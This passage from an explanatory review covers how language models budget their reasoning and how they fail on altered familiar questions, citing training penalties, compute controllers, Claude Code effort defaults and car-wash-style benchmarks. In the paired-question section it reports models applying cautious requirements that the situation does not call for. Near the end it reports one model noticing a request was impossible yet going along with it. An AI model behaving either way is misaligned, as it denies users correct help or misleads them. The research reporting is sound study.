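The Atari agent learned to decide less often because its designers penalized it for every decision. Developers can similarly penalize a language model during training for how much it reasons. They can also leave the model unchanged and add a controller, a separate rule or small program that allots computation while the model works. Or they can offer an effort setting, which stays at the provider's default unless someone changes it. Developers can combine all three, which makes it hard to tell from outside why a model stopped thinking when it did.

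### Charging for length during training

De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, turned the value of computation into a training reward. The computation here is a chain of thought, the text a model writes before its answer. If *x* is the question, *y* the correct answer and *z* the chain of thought, the reward is

R = log P(y | x, z) − log P(y | x) − γ · length(z)

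The first two terms measure how much the reasoning raises the probability that the model gives the correct answer. The last term penalises every token, and the researchers set γ at 0.1. The probabilities come from the model being trained, so the method needs no second model to grade the reasoning.

In each round of training, the model writes four chains of thought for every question, and a program keeps those that score above the average for that question. The researchers then train the original model to imitate the chains that remain, and the resulting model writes the chains for the next round. They ran five rounds, increasing the number of questions from 1,024 to 4,096. The questions covered school science, common sense, school mathematics and logical deduction.

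Suppose the four chains for one question make the correct answer about equally likely, but are 40, 60, 80 and 100 tokens long. Their length penalties are 4, 6, 8 and 10, so the program keeps the two shortest. The probability of answering correctly without any reasoning, P(y | x), is the same for all four chains, so it cancels out when the program compares each chain's score with the average. The training therefore favours chains with a better trade-off between accuracy and length than the model's other chains. It doesn't directly test whether reasoning was better than answering without it, which is the central comparison in the original theory.

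De Sabbata and colleagues compared their method with STaR, an earlier method that trains on any chain of reasoning that leads to a correct answer, regardless of its length. They tested both on new questions of the four types used in training, and on MMLU-CF, a multiple-choice test covering many other subjects. They rescaled accuracy before averaging it over the tests.

| Model | Training method | Accuracy, trained types | Tokens | Accuracy, MMLU-CF | Tokens |
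|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | STaR | 47.4% | 223 | 27.0% | 151 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Rational metareasoning | 50.1% | 171 | 29.5% | 96 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | STaR | 61.9% | 215 | 40.2% | 154 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Rational metareasoning | 63.5% | 146 | 36.4% | 111 |

On the types of question they were trained on, the models used 23% and 32% fewer tokens than with STaR, and were slightly more accurate. Compared with untrained models that saw a few worked examples in the prompt, they used 35% and 42% fewer. But on MMLU-CF, the larger model's accuracy was 3.8 points lower than with STaR. The confidence intervals just overlap, so the difference may be due to chance, but MMLU-CF was the only test with questions unlike those in training.

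A model could also save tokens by thinking less about everything, without learning when thinking is useful. To check this, De Sabbata and colleagues called a question easy if the model could answer it correctly without reasoning. The smaller model became more selective. Its reasoning was 50% shorter on easy questions than on hard ones, compared with 34% for STaR. The larger model's reasoning was 36% shorter on easy questions with either method. Compared with STaR, its reasoning was about 31% shorter on both easy and hard questions, so it had learned to reason less overall without becoming more selective.

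### Charging an agent for its plans

De Sabbata and colleagues tested only single questions. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, applied a similar penalty to agents in Crafter, a game inspired by Minecraft in which the player gathers resources, makes tools and tries to survive. At each step, the model either writes a new plan and then an action, or keeps its previous plan and writes only an action.

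Models that were simply told to plan only when necessary often planned at every step or not at all. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters, told to plan at fixed intervals, did best when the intervals were of intermediate length.

They then trained a smaller Llama model, with 8 billion parameters, in two stages. First it imitated 1,024 games played by the larger model, which had planned every 2 to 12 steps. Then they used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for progress in the game and penalising it for the tokens in its plans. Without the first stage, a model that could plan did worse than one that never planned.

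After both stages, the small model scored 0.387, compared with 0.379 for the large one, and generated 85% fewer tokens. But the large model had no training on Crafter, so the small model's practice at the game explains some of this result. The second stage also seems to have improved the agent's judgement of its own plans. According to a language model that graded them, the agent appropriately dropped 41% of its plans, up from 35% after the first stage.

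When Paglieri and colleagues increased the penalty for planning, the agents planned less and played almost as well. The researchers suggest that a well-trained agent absorbs the planning into its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. If so, the penalty leads the agent to do by default what it once had to plan, which is efficient while the game stays the same. The researchers didn't change the rules after training, so they couldn't tell whether such an agent would start planning again when it needed to.

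A person can also steer the agent by writing its plans. With human-written plans, the trained agent completed the game by collecting diamonds, which no agent did on its own.

### Running the same step twice

Researchers can test what extra thinking is worth by running an agent twice from the same situation and letting it think longer in one run. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a controller on such comparisons in *PORA*. Their program saves the agent's exact state partway through a task and makes two copies. In the tests with apps and memory tools, one copy gets up to 128 tokens of reasoning for its next step and the other gets up to 1,024. Both then follow the same rules until the task ends.

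Letting an agent think for longer can reduce the total computation it uses. An agent that thinks too briefly about a calendar with conflicting records might write the wrong entry, then need two more steps to correct it.

A small neural network learns to predict two things from the agent's history: how much the long allowance would improve the final result, and how much total processing it would save. The controller then calculates

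score = predicted improvement + 0.05 × predicted saving − charge for using up the budget

and grants the long allowance if the score is zero or more. The charge reflects what later steps may need. In the app and memory tests, the agent has 8,192 reasoning tokens for at most 20 steps. If every allowance counts in full, it can afford the long one at no more than six of the 20 steps.

Yan and colleagues compared the controller with versions of the same agent that always received the short or the long allowance:

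| Test | Always short | Always long | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: key-value | 74.2% | 73.5% | 77.4% |
| Memory: vector | 71.0% | 74.8% | 81.3% |
| Memory: running summary | 79.4% | 83.9% | 81.3% |
| Programming | 68.3% | 73.0% | 73.8% |
| Retail customer service | 70.0% | 70.0% | 72.5% |
| Mathematics | 91.8% | 95.0% | 95.4% |

The controller beat both fixed allowances in five of the six tests, though some of the gaps are tiny. In customer service, it completed one more conversation out of 40. In programming, it solved one more of the 126 problems than always thinking longer did, and used half the tokens.

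The paper also reports that the system beat other published methods by 17 to 33 points on the memory tests. Most of that lead comes from parts of the agent other than the varying allowance. On key-value memory, the best other method scored 44.5%, while Yan and colleagues' agent already scored 74.2% with the short allowance at every step.

Shuffling the controller's training data, so that each result was matched with the wrong situation, gave a better test of what it had learned. Trained on the shuffled data, the controller solved 83 programming problems instead of 93. It had evidently learned something from the paired runs about when to think, although each copy ran only once and chance affected the results.

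The same method could test whether saving effort makes an agent follow an outdated routine. A researcher could change the environment, copy the agent just afterwards and give one copy more time to think. Yan and colleagues didn't run this test, and they fitted a separate controller for each family of tasks. The controller takes account of failed tool calls and unfinished repairs, so it might respond to a change that produces an error message. It would have less evidence of a change if the tools kept working but returned outdated information.

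A simpler controller can assess a question before the model starts answering it. Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization*, trained one to set how many answers a model generates, from 1 to 16, with the most common taken as the final answer. It uses features such as the question's length, whether it contains fractions, and words that suggest several steps, along with a measure of uncertainty from one quick model call. On competition mathematics, DeepSeek-V3 got 56.2% right with an average of 1.87 answers per question, compared with 51.7% when it always generated two.

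Automatic routing, which sends easy questions to a small model and hard ones to a large one, depends on a similar judgement. It could easily misroute the car-wash question to the small model because the question is short and contains no numbers.

### Stopping when the samples agree

A controller can also work without training, by having the model propose its next action several times. If the proposals differ, the step is probably difficult. *Don't Overthink It* (Sethi, 2026) uses this idea in a controller called TrACE, which generates two proposals and acts at once if they match. Otherwise it generates more, one at a time, until at least 75% match or it reaches a limit.

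Sethi tested TrACE with a small model, Qwen 2.5 3B, on 30 text-based tasks that involved finding an object in a house and putting it somewhere else. With a limit of eight proposals, TrACE used 16.3 model calls per task, while a method that always asked for eight used 46.9. Both succeeded on 36.7% of the tasks, as did an agent that asked for one proposal per step and used 5.9 calls. Extra proposals therefore did not improve the success rate on these tasks, and TrACE only reduced the number of unnecessary ones. Extra proposals helped a little on 50 school mathematics problems, where TrACE got 84% right with 3.6 calls per problem and a single call got 78%.

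CATTS, described by Lee, Erdogan and colleagues (2026) in *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents*, uses disagreement among a model's proposed actions to decide when to think about them further. At every step on a website, the model proposes five actions. If they mostly agree, the agent takes the most popular one. If the vote is close, the agent calls the same model again as an arbiter, to compare the proposals and choose one. Lee and colleagues had found that an arbiter consulted at every step sometimes overruled a correct majority.

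On WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 web tasks, CATTS succeeded 47.9% of the time. Always taking the most popular action succeeded 42.4% of the time and always consulting the arbiter 42.8%, and both used more tokens than CATTS. On the longer tasks of Online-Mind2Web, the three methods succeeded 32.0%, 20.2% and 27.4% of the time, respectively. The CATTS figures are for the best threshold for calling the arbiter. Its average over all the thresholds tried on WebArena-Lite was 45.6%, still higher than both alternatives. Using a single proposal per step on WebArena-Lite succeeded 38.8% of the time, with less than a quarter of the tokens that CATTS used.

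Both controllers have the same weakness as the networks that would all classify the paving over the trench as safe, because outputs can agree and still be wrong.

Suppose a website changes what a familiar button does, and the model still chooses that button 95% of the time. Two proposals will both be wrong about 90% of the time, and TrACE will then act without sampling a third. All five proposals in CATTS will be wrong about 77% of the time, and the agent will act without calling the arbiter. More samples would usually repeat the mistake. If the model instead chose each of two buttons half the time, two proposals would differ half the time. These controllers therefore use the least computation when the model makes the same mistake consistently, which can easily happen when it follows an outdated routine.

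Neither paper measured how often the proposals agreed on a wrong action, but Sethi's call counts give a rough idea. With a limit of four proposals, TrACE used 15.1 calls per task. If its runs lasted about six steps, as the other methods' runs did, the first two proposals matched at roughly three steps in four. Yet the model failed 63% of the tasks. Agreement was still somewhat informative, since steps with high agreement were more common in successful runs.

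### The same problem in a longer context

The length of a model's reasoning can change even when nobody adjusts a reward, a controller or a setting. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, gave reasoning models the same problems under several conditions. The problem appeared alone, after a long and irrelevant passage from Shakespeare's plays, together with a second problem, or as the second question in a conversation. These are the results for 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems, alone and after the Shakespeare:

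| Model | Reasoning tokens, alone | After Shakespeare | Accuracy, alone | After Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 28,771 | 16,415 | 74.5% | 67.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 9,240 | 6,252 | 72.7% | 67.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 24,180 | 11,876 | 73.8% | 64.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 23,090 | 19,879 | 82.8% | 80.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 29,615 | 23,380 | 74.8% | 70.8% |

The largest reduction in reasoning, 74%, was for Gemini 3 Flash Preview on graduate-level science questions that came second in a conversation. Its accuracy fell only from 89.6% to 88.7%, so it had not needed much of the missing reasoning. One model, Kimi K2 Thinking, instead reasoned slightly longer about olympiad problems that came second. When Rodionov and colleagues studied 30 olympiad problems more closely with two of the models, accuracy fell mainly on the medium and hard problems.

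The models mostly cut back on checking their answers. On an easier set of mathematics problems, Qwen3-32B used 12% fewer tokens to reach its first candidate answer when text from Shakespeare preceded the problem, but 36% fewer after it. The researchers also took nearly finished reasoning, removed the last 64 tokens and had the model write them again. With no extra text before the problem, the model ended its reasoning within those tokens 21% of the time. With 16,000 tokens of extra text, it did so 46% of the time, and it wrote words such as "wait" and "alternatively" less often.

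They also asked the model to rate its confidence in unfinished reasoning that it had produced after the Shakespeare. It gave its highest rating to 41% of these passages when it saw them without the plays and 85% when it saw them with the plays. An agent that uses confidence to decide whether to keep thinking could therefore stop too early because of text unrelated to the problem.

Asking for more effort didn't remove the effect. A prompt demanding maximum effort made gpt-oss-120b reason about 14% longer, with or without the Shakespeare, so the gap between the two conditions stayed at 51%. Adding an instruction to check everything again at the end of the reasoning raised Gemma's accuracy from 67.0% to 68.3% if the Shakespeare remained, and to 71.8% if it was removed. The irrelevant text evidently made the checks less effective as well as less frequent.

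The experiments don't show that models shorten their reasoning to save effort. Rodionov and colleagues found the same shortening in an early version of the Olmo 3 model that had learned to reason only by imitating examples, so a length penalty during reinforcement learning can't explain it there. They suspect that self-checking fails partly because the inputs differ from those in training. When they trained this version further on examples with irrelevant text mixed in, its reasoning returned almost to full length. However, adding 32,000 tokens of Shakespeare still lowered its accuracy by 2.3 points, compared with 3.1 before the further training.

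An agent that works for hours accumulates old messages and tool output, so it may have the same problem. But the researchers used artificial contexts and didn't test agents.

### Doing too much on a simple task

Yin and Feng (2026), in *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?*, worry about the opposite failure, where an agent does too much work on a simple task. They describe an agent that spent several minutes rereading a personal website's project to replace one icon, which took a two-line change. They propose that an agent should estimate from the instruction how much of a project it needs to understand, make the smallest edit that could work, and look further only if a test fails.

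In their main experiment, this cut costs by 85% and the number of files opened by 92% compared with a program that opened every file. Compared with a program that opened only files relevant to its search, the saving was 16%. The experiment simulated 121 edits by hand-written programs and used no language model.

Yin and Feng also had GPT-4o, a much older model than today's best, make five changes to a real software library, three times each. It opened only one to four of the ten files on average, even when they told it to read everything first. Their method used 18% fewer tokens than the read-everything prompt and 4% fewer than an ordinary agent prompt. The method succeeded in 14 of 15 runs, the read-everything prompt in 12, and the ordinary prompt in all 15. So the agent did some unnecessary reading, but far less than in the simulation.

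The simulation better shows what happens when an agent underestimates a task. In 18 of the edits, the instruction seemed to involve only one file, but another file also needed to change. The program underestimated all 18 but still completed them, because a failed test made it search further. When the researchers removed that step, it failed all 18.

Yin and Feng then reworded every instruction to avoid the keywords that the program used for its estimates. The program underestimated 33% of the tasks instead of 15%, but it still completed all of them, and the average cost rose by only 8.7%. A quick first guess was safe here because a reliable test caught every mistake. The delivery robot has no such test when it reads an out-of-date list of works, since nothing fails until the robot reaches the trench.

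### One effort setting for many users

An effort setting applies to whole classes of work and is often chosen before anyone knows what the next task will be. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes in unusual detail how the company changed this setting in Claude Code, its programming agent. In February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code with the effort set to "high". Some users complained that the model occasionally thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen.

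In Anthropic's internal tests, "medium" effort gave slightly less intelligent results with much less delay on most tasks. It also avoided the occasional very long waits and let users do more within their usage limits. On 4 March, the company made medium effort the default and explained the change in a message inside the program.

Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the effort setting easier to see and change, but most people left it at "medium". After more complaints, the company reversed the decision on 7 April. Later that month, the default was "high" for most models and the even higher "xhigh" for Opus 4.7.

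A small average loss can hide a large loss on a few tasks. Suppose lower effort cuts the success rate by 20 percentage points on 5% of tasks and makes no difference to the rest. The average falls by only one point, which a company might reasonably accept in return for faster answers. But a programmer who gives the agent 40 tasks a day would give it two of the affected ones on average, and those might be the tasks that matter most. Anthropic didn't publish its scores for different kinds of task, so it isn't clear whether the losses followed this pattern.

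A second change shows that the choice of tests matters too. On 16 April, Anthropic told Claude Code to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and to keep most final answers to 100 words. Several weeks of internal testing had found no loss of quality. When a broader set of tests was run later, scores fell by 3% on one of them, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

Users' behaviour doesn't show that most of them preferred "medium". Some probably did, but others may never have thought about the setting, or may have blamed bad code on a hard problem or a weak model instead. People also leave some defaults alone because reconsidering them takes effort, so the provider's choice matters even when users are free to change it.

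Some of the complaints made before the reversal may have been about a separate bug that overlapped with the change, so the complaints are imperfect evidence about effort. From 26 March to 10 April, the bug repeatedly deleted Claude's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, which made the agent forgetful and repetitive.

The episode also didn't test how Claude handles new situations. Anthropic changed how much the model thought, but nobody systematically changed the tasks so that a familiar method stopped working. The drop in quality that users noticed could have come entirely from more mistakes on difficult but familiar code.

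## Familiar answers to altered questions

In February 2026, a Mastodon user posted a question about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. They need to drive, because the car has to be there. All four chat assistants the user tried recommended walking, which is usually good advice for a short trip.

The usual advice assumes that only the person has to make the trip. That assumption is false here, but the question looks ordinary, much like the water-jar problem that the practised method can't solve.

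### Fifty-three models and 10,000 people

In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich asked each model to answer the question with "walk" or "drive" and give its reasoning. On a single run, 42 wrongly said walk. Wunderlich then asked every model ten more times, and only five were right every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite and Grok-4. GPT-5 was right seven times, and 33 models were never right. The polling platform Rapidata gave 10,000 people the same choice, and 71.5% said drive.

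Most of the wrong answers gave the same reasons, that 50 metres is a short distance and that walking saves fuel. Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer mentioned that an automatic wash might require the car, but still recommended walking. Perplexity's Sonar correctly answered "drive" on the single run, but on the grounds that walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving. In the ten later runs it repeated this argument but answered "walk" every time. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that a model has accounted for the need to have the car at the wash.

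By July 2026, some leading models had stopped making this kind of mistake and others had not. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 16 everyday scenarios in which an object has to be at the destination. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro always chose correctly, but GPT-5.4 did so 47% of the time. *The Carwash Test, Part II* (chorrocks), a small retest of the car wash question, reported that most models still failed.

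Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, tested two slightly newer models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Each of their 1,145 requests involves something impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and includes figures that could prompt a calculation. Opus 4.7 identified the problem and declined to go along with it in 54.8% of cases, and GPT-5.5 in 45.5%. Wu and colleagues selected requests that a strong model had failed, so these results overstate how often models fail this way in ordinary use. None of these studies covers the flagship models released later in 2026.

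The original question has also become too famous to be a good test. When Opper, the company behind the 53-model test, later asked a panel of models the question, one answer cited the published results and named models that pass.

### The pull of a short distance

Li and colleagues measured how strongly seven models with downloadable weights lean towards walking. They calculated

s = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

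where P is the probability that the model gives that word as its answer. A positive score favours walking, and a score of 2.2 means that "walk" is about nine times as probable as "drive". They took the probabilities straight after the question, before the model could write any reasoning. The score therefore measures the model's default.

Six of the seven models preferred walking in all six wordings of the car wash question. To find out why, Li and colleagues varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and did the same for a coffee shop, where walking is fine if the shop is close.

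The car wash score fell gradually as the distance grew, along a curve much like the one for coffee. The correlation between the two curves was between 0.80 and 0.97 in every model. If the need to bring the car had determined the answer, the score would have stayed below zero at every distance. This hidden requirement lowered the whole curve by a roughly constant amount, which was often too little to bring the score below zero at short distances.

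Qwen3-32B, for example, scored 8.4 for coffee 10 metres away and 4.9 for a car wash at the same distance. For the car wash, it still preferred walking at 1 kilometre and first preferred driving at 2 kilometres, compared with 5 kilometres for coffee.

GPT-OSS-120B was the only model that preferred driving in all six wordings. Its preference for walking to coffee 10 metres away was weak, with a score of 0.9, so a small effect from the hidden requirement was enough to make it favour driving. When Wunderlich prompted the same model for its reasoning, its answer was "drive" in only one of ten runs. The two tests differed in wording and format, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a model can lose a correct default answer when it gives its reasoning.

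A hidden requirement can lead models to the correct answer without deciding it on its own. Li and colleagues also varied the price at a cheap shop that doesn't offer the service needed, and the distance someone would have to carry a heavy purchase. The curves again had similar shapes with and without the requirement, but this time the requirement shifted them far enough that most models chose correctly at every price or distance.

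### Which requirements models miss

To see how common such failures are, Li and colleagues wrote a benchmark of 500 questions and tested 14 models on it, ten times each. The main part has 142 questions in which a hidden requirement rules out the tempting answer. The models answered these correctly 84.2% of the time on average, with scores ranging from 70.6% for GPT-OSS-120B to 93.5% for Kimi K2.5.

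The models did worst when an object had to be at the destination, as in the car wash question, with an average of 61.5%. Their averages ranged from 82% to 93% for the other four kinds of requirement, which involved tools that can't do the job, conditions that don't hold, services a place doesn't offer, and overlooked steps or opening hours.

Accuracy also depended on the strength of the tempting cue. Nineteen scenarios came in three versions that varied this strength, for example by placing the car wash 50 metres, ten minutes' walk or two miles away. Accuracy was 70.0% with the strongest cue, 76.1% with the intermediate one and 84.3% with the weakest.

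The benchmark also included rewritten questions without the hidden requirement, such as one about going to the car wash to buy a gift card, where walking is the better answer. Average accuracy on these was only 73.9%, which suggests that some models had answered the original car wash question correctly because they tend to favour driving. But the rewrites differed in length from the originals by about ten words on average, and the model that graded the answers could see the hidden requirement. Li and colleagues therefore built a more careful set of question pairs.

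### Paired questions and selectivity

Suppose a model answers "drive" whatever the errand is. It will get full marks on a test made up of car wash questions, but it will get the gift-card question wrong.

Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of questions that differ by a small edit. In one pair, changing "couch" to "lamp" makes the object light enough to carry and reverses which choice is better. Five people judged each version, and a pair counted only if at least four agreed on the answer to each. Ten models then answered every question seven times.

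Call the action that satisfies the hidden requirement the cautious one. Selectivity is

S = pA − pR

where pA is the probability that the model chooses the cautious action when the requirement applies, and pR is the probability that it does so after the edit has removed the requirement. A perfect model has pA = 1 and pR = 0, so S = 1. The model that always says "drive" has pA = 1 and pR = 1, so S = 0.

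The fair score is the average accuracy over both versions, ½(pA + 1 − pR). A one-sided test reports only pA, which exceeds the fair score by

pA − ½(pA + 1 − pR) = ½[pR − (1 − pA)]

The term pR is the rate at which the model applies a requirement that isn't there, and 1 − pA is the rate at which it misses one that is. A one-sided test therefore flatters any model that over-applies requirements more often than it misses them. All ten models did:

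| Model | Cautious when required (pA) | Cautious when not required (pR) | Selectivity (S) | pA where an object must be present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
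| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 | – |

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement, so a test that counted only missed requirements would rank it first. It ranks fourth on selectivity because it took the cautious action in 18% of the cases that didn't call for it. The human figures somewhat overstate human performance, since the pairs in the test were selected based on agreement among the same people.

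The pattern is different in the 16 scenarios where an object has to be present. In these, the ten models together missed the requirement 27% of the time and over-applied it 19% of the time. So the car wash failure is real, but it is a poor guide to how models treat hidden requirements in general, because they are more often too cautious.

Paired questions can also lead to a different conclusion about whether a fix works. On the 500-question benchmark, telling GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions before answering raised the share of questions it got right all ten times from 65.8% to 74.8%. On the pairs, the same instruction lowered its selectivity by 0.04, though the drop could be due to chance. The two tests differ in several ways, so it is unclear why their results disagree.

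Li and colleagues tried three such instructions on four models. Only one of the twelve combinations gave a reliable gain. DeepSeek R1 improved by 0.04 when it first broke the goal into steps. A fourth instruction, to imagine that the most obvious resource or place was unavailable, raised that model's rate of unnecessary caution by 0.31 but hardly changed its accuracy when a requirement did apply.

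Automatic grading can fail in the same way. When a grading model was given the original requirement alongside an edited question, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong.

### Writing down the goal first

Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, tested six prompts on Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the car wash 100 metres away and 20 trials for each prompt. With no instructions, the model's answer was never "drive". With the STAR prompt, which had the model work through the situation, task, action and result in that order, the answer was "drive" in 17 of 20 trials (85%).

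Supplying facts helped much less. When Jo told the model what car the user had and that it was parked in the driveway at home, the model answered "drive" in only six trials. Combining these facts with STAR raised the score to 19.

The task step seems to have made the difference. In all 17 correct answers, the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash, while in the three wrong ones it described the task mainly in terms of the person. STAR also made errors a little harder to correct. When Jo asked how the car would get washed if the user walked, the model corrected its answer in two of those three cases, compared with at least 95% under the prompts without STAR.

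A second study, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), showed how easily the benefit can disappear. With the short STAR prompt, the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in all 100 trials. Jo then placed the same four steps inside the prompt of a job interview coaching program, InterviewMate, which is more than 60 lines long. With this longer prompt, the model was right in none of 20 trials for one user profile and six of 20 for another.

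Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to answer before its reasoning can inform the answer. In one manual test with the program, the model began with "Walk", worked through the four steps, concluded that the car had to be there, and finally recommended driving.

That explanation is plausible, but the long prompt differed from the short one in other ways too. It included instructions to play a job candidate and to keep most answers to between 30 and 60 words. Jo didn't test the instructions separately or try prompts of intermediate length. The second study also had no trials without STAR, so although the model did badly with the long prompt, we can't tell how much of STAR's benefit remained.

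Both studies are small and use one question and one family of models. With 20 trials, a score of 17 is compatible with a true success rate of about 62% to 97%. Neither study included a paired question such as the gift-card errand, so a prompt that just made the model more likely to recommend driving would have looked equally successful.

### Familiar symptoms in unusual patients

Doctors learn that a drowsy patient on blood thinners may be bleeding into the brain. *Limitations of Large Language Models in Clinical Problem-Solving Arising from Inflexible Reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) includes a question in which such a bleed is impossible. The patient is lethargic and takes two blood thinners, but a fictional condition has left him with no brain. The correct answer is to ask for more history, but GPT-4o chose to reverse the blood thinner because of a possible brain bleed.

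The test has 100 multiple-choice questions of this kind, designed to produce the Einstellung effect that Luchins found in his water-jar experiments. Most models scored below 50%. The best were Gemini 1.5 Pro, with 50%, and o1, an early reasoning model, with 48%. Five physicians averaged 66%. The models were also overconfident, in that they often gave the same wrong answer each time.

A year later, many of the same researchers repeated the test with newer models (Shidara, Prem and colleagues, 2026, *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving*). Claude 4.1 Opus scored 75%, which was not significantly different from the physicians' 66%. The scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Grok-4 Fast with reasoning also did not differ significantly from the physicians' score. Models without reasoning still did poorly.

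On 20 of the questions, most of the physicians were wrong. Claude 4.1 Opus was reliably right on 55% of these and reliably wrong on 25%, so strong models don't simply share people's blind spots. But the comparison is unfair to the physicians, because the researchers picked these questions for their low physician scores.

Part of the improvement may come from exposure to the test, since Kim and colleagues had put the questions online. The test also doesn't pair its altered questions with ordinary versions. If the patient with no brain became an ordinary patient, a doctor should worry about bleeding again, but a model that just tends to ask for more history would give the same answer. That tendency can't explain the whole score, because only 53 of the questions offer the option to seek more information.

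### Changing only the numbers

Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, made a smaller alteration by changing the numbers in a word problem. Alice has *N* brothers and *M* sisters. How many sisters does her brother have? The answer is *M* + 1, because Alice is his sister too. Replacing *N* and *M* with other small numbers changes neither the method nor the difficulty.

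GPT-4's success rate nevertheless ranged from close to zero on one version to close to 100% on another, over 60 trials of each. The success rates of GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus also varied widely. The same models did well on related questions that needed only part of the method, such as how many girls there are in the family, whatever the numbers were. They could handle the arithmetic and the family relationships separately.

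The correct method still works when the numbers change, so the change isn't a novelty in the narrow sense. A model that used this method would have been right on every version. The large swings suggest that these models relied on something else, which happened to give the right answer for some numbers.

Training on a problem can hide this weakness. Nezhurina and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the Alice problem, and its success rate rose from near zero to near 100% on most versions. It still did badly on a very similar problem involving both Alice and Bob. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed the same pattern without this extra training, possibly because the original problem had appeared online before the model's release.

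Reasoning models did better than ordinary ones but still fluctuated. On a version about friends instead of siblings, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 59%, although it scored 97% on much harder mathematics problems. A smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored 94% on the hard problems and 0.3% on the friends version. OpenAI's o1-preview fluctuated much less. All these models date from 2023 to early 2025, so the exact scores are a poor guide to current models, but the method would work just as well on them.

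### Is the model saving effort?

If models answer "walk" to save effort, those that reason first should do better. Some of Wunderlich's results fit this. Grok 4.1 was right eight times out of ten with reasoning and never without it. But Kimi K2 Thinking, another reasoning model, was right only twice, while the lightweight Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite was right every time. The medical results are also hard to use as evidence about effort, because Shidara and colleagues ran every reasoning model at its highest setting, and models with and without reasoning usually differ in training as well.

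Longer answers alone aren't enough. In Jo's first study, telling Claude to act as an expert adviser lengthened its answers and raised the median response time from 4.6 to 7.6 seconds, but it still never said "drive". With the STAR prompt, Claude took only slightly longer, at 7.9 seconds, and was right 85% of the time. Li and colleagues likewise found that asking models to think step by step changed their selectivity by about 0.01 at most, but those models were already running at their normal reasoning settings, so the request may have added little.

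The prominent distance is a better-supported cause than saving effort. In the sweeps, shorter distances made the models more likely to choose walking, and stronger cues lowered accuracy on the 500-question benchmark. In the test by Wu and colleagues, models failed more often on requests with more irrelevant figures. Saving effort could still be a cause, since a model that thinks little might rely on whatever stands out. But some failures happened after the model had done the necessary thinking. In 44% of its answers, GLM-5.1 noticed the impossibility and went along with the request anyway, which looks more like excessive compliance.

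Another possible cause is that one answer was far more common in training. Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Scale*, told models to give a familiar constant a new value, for example to treat π as 500, and then asked questions that depended on it. Models often answered using the usual value. On the hardest questions, where constants were swapped for very different ones, Llama's 8-billion-parameter model used the usual value on 3 of 15 questions and its 405-billion-parameter model on 8. The instruction stated the change, so the models didn't have to discover it.

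The increase with size is less surprising because larger models had more opportunities to make this mistake. An answer counted as a return to the old value only if the model had answered correctly before the change, and larger models answer hard questions correctly more often.

Ambiguous wording may explain some of the car wash answers. A reader could imagine that the car is already at the car wash, or that the asker only wants to look at the prices. More than a quarter of the people polled said "walk". But Jo's prompt with the car parked in the driveway removed most of that ambiguity, and Claude still recommended walking in 14 of 20 trials.

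Li and colleagues tested a more direct clarification by adding a clause that stated the hidden requirement, such as that the couch is too heavy to carry. This raised Llama 4 Scout's accuracy by 16 percentage points more than adding an irrelevant clause of similar length. With the requirement stated, every model was right at least 95% of the time, so the models can use the requirement once they have it. The test can't show why they missed it, because stating the requirement at once makes the question clearer, makes the requirement more prominent and saves the model the work of finding it.

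### An experiment that would separate the causes

The four explanations predict different remedies:

| Explanation | What should help |
|---|---|
| The model saves effort | More reasoning, with the question unchanged |
| A prominent cue misleads it | A less prominent cue, with the amount of reasoning unchanged |
| One answer was much more common in training | Training on more cases where that answer is wrong |
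| The wording is ambiguous | Removing the other readings, without stating the requirement |

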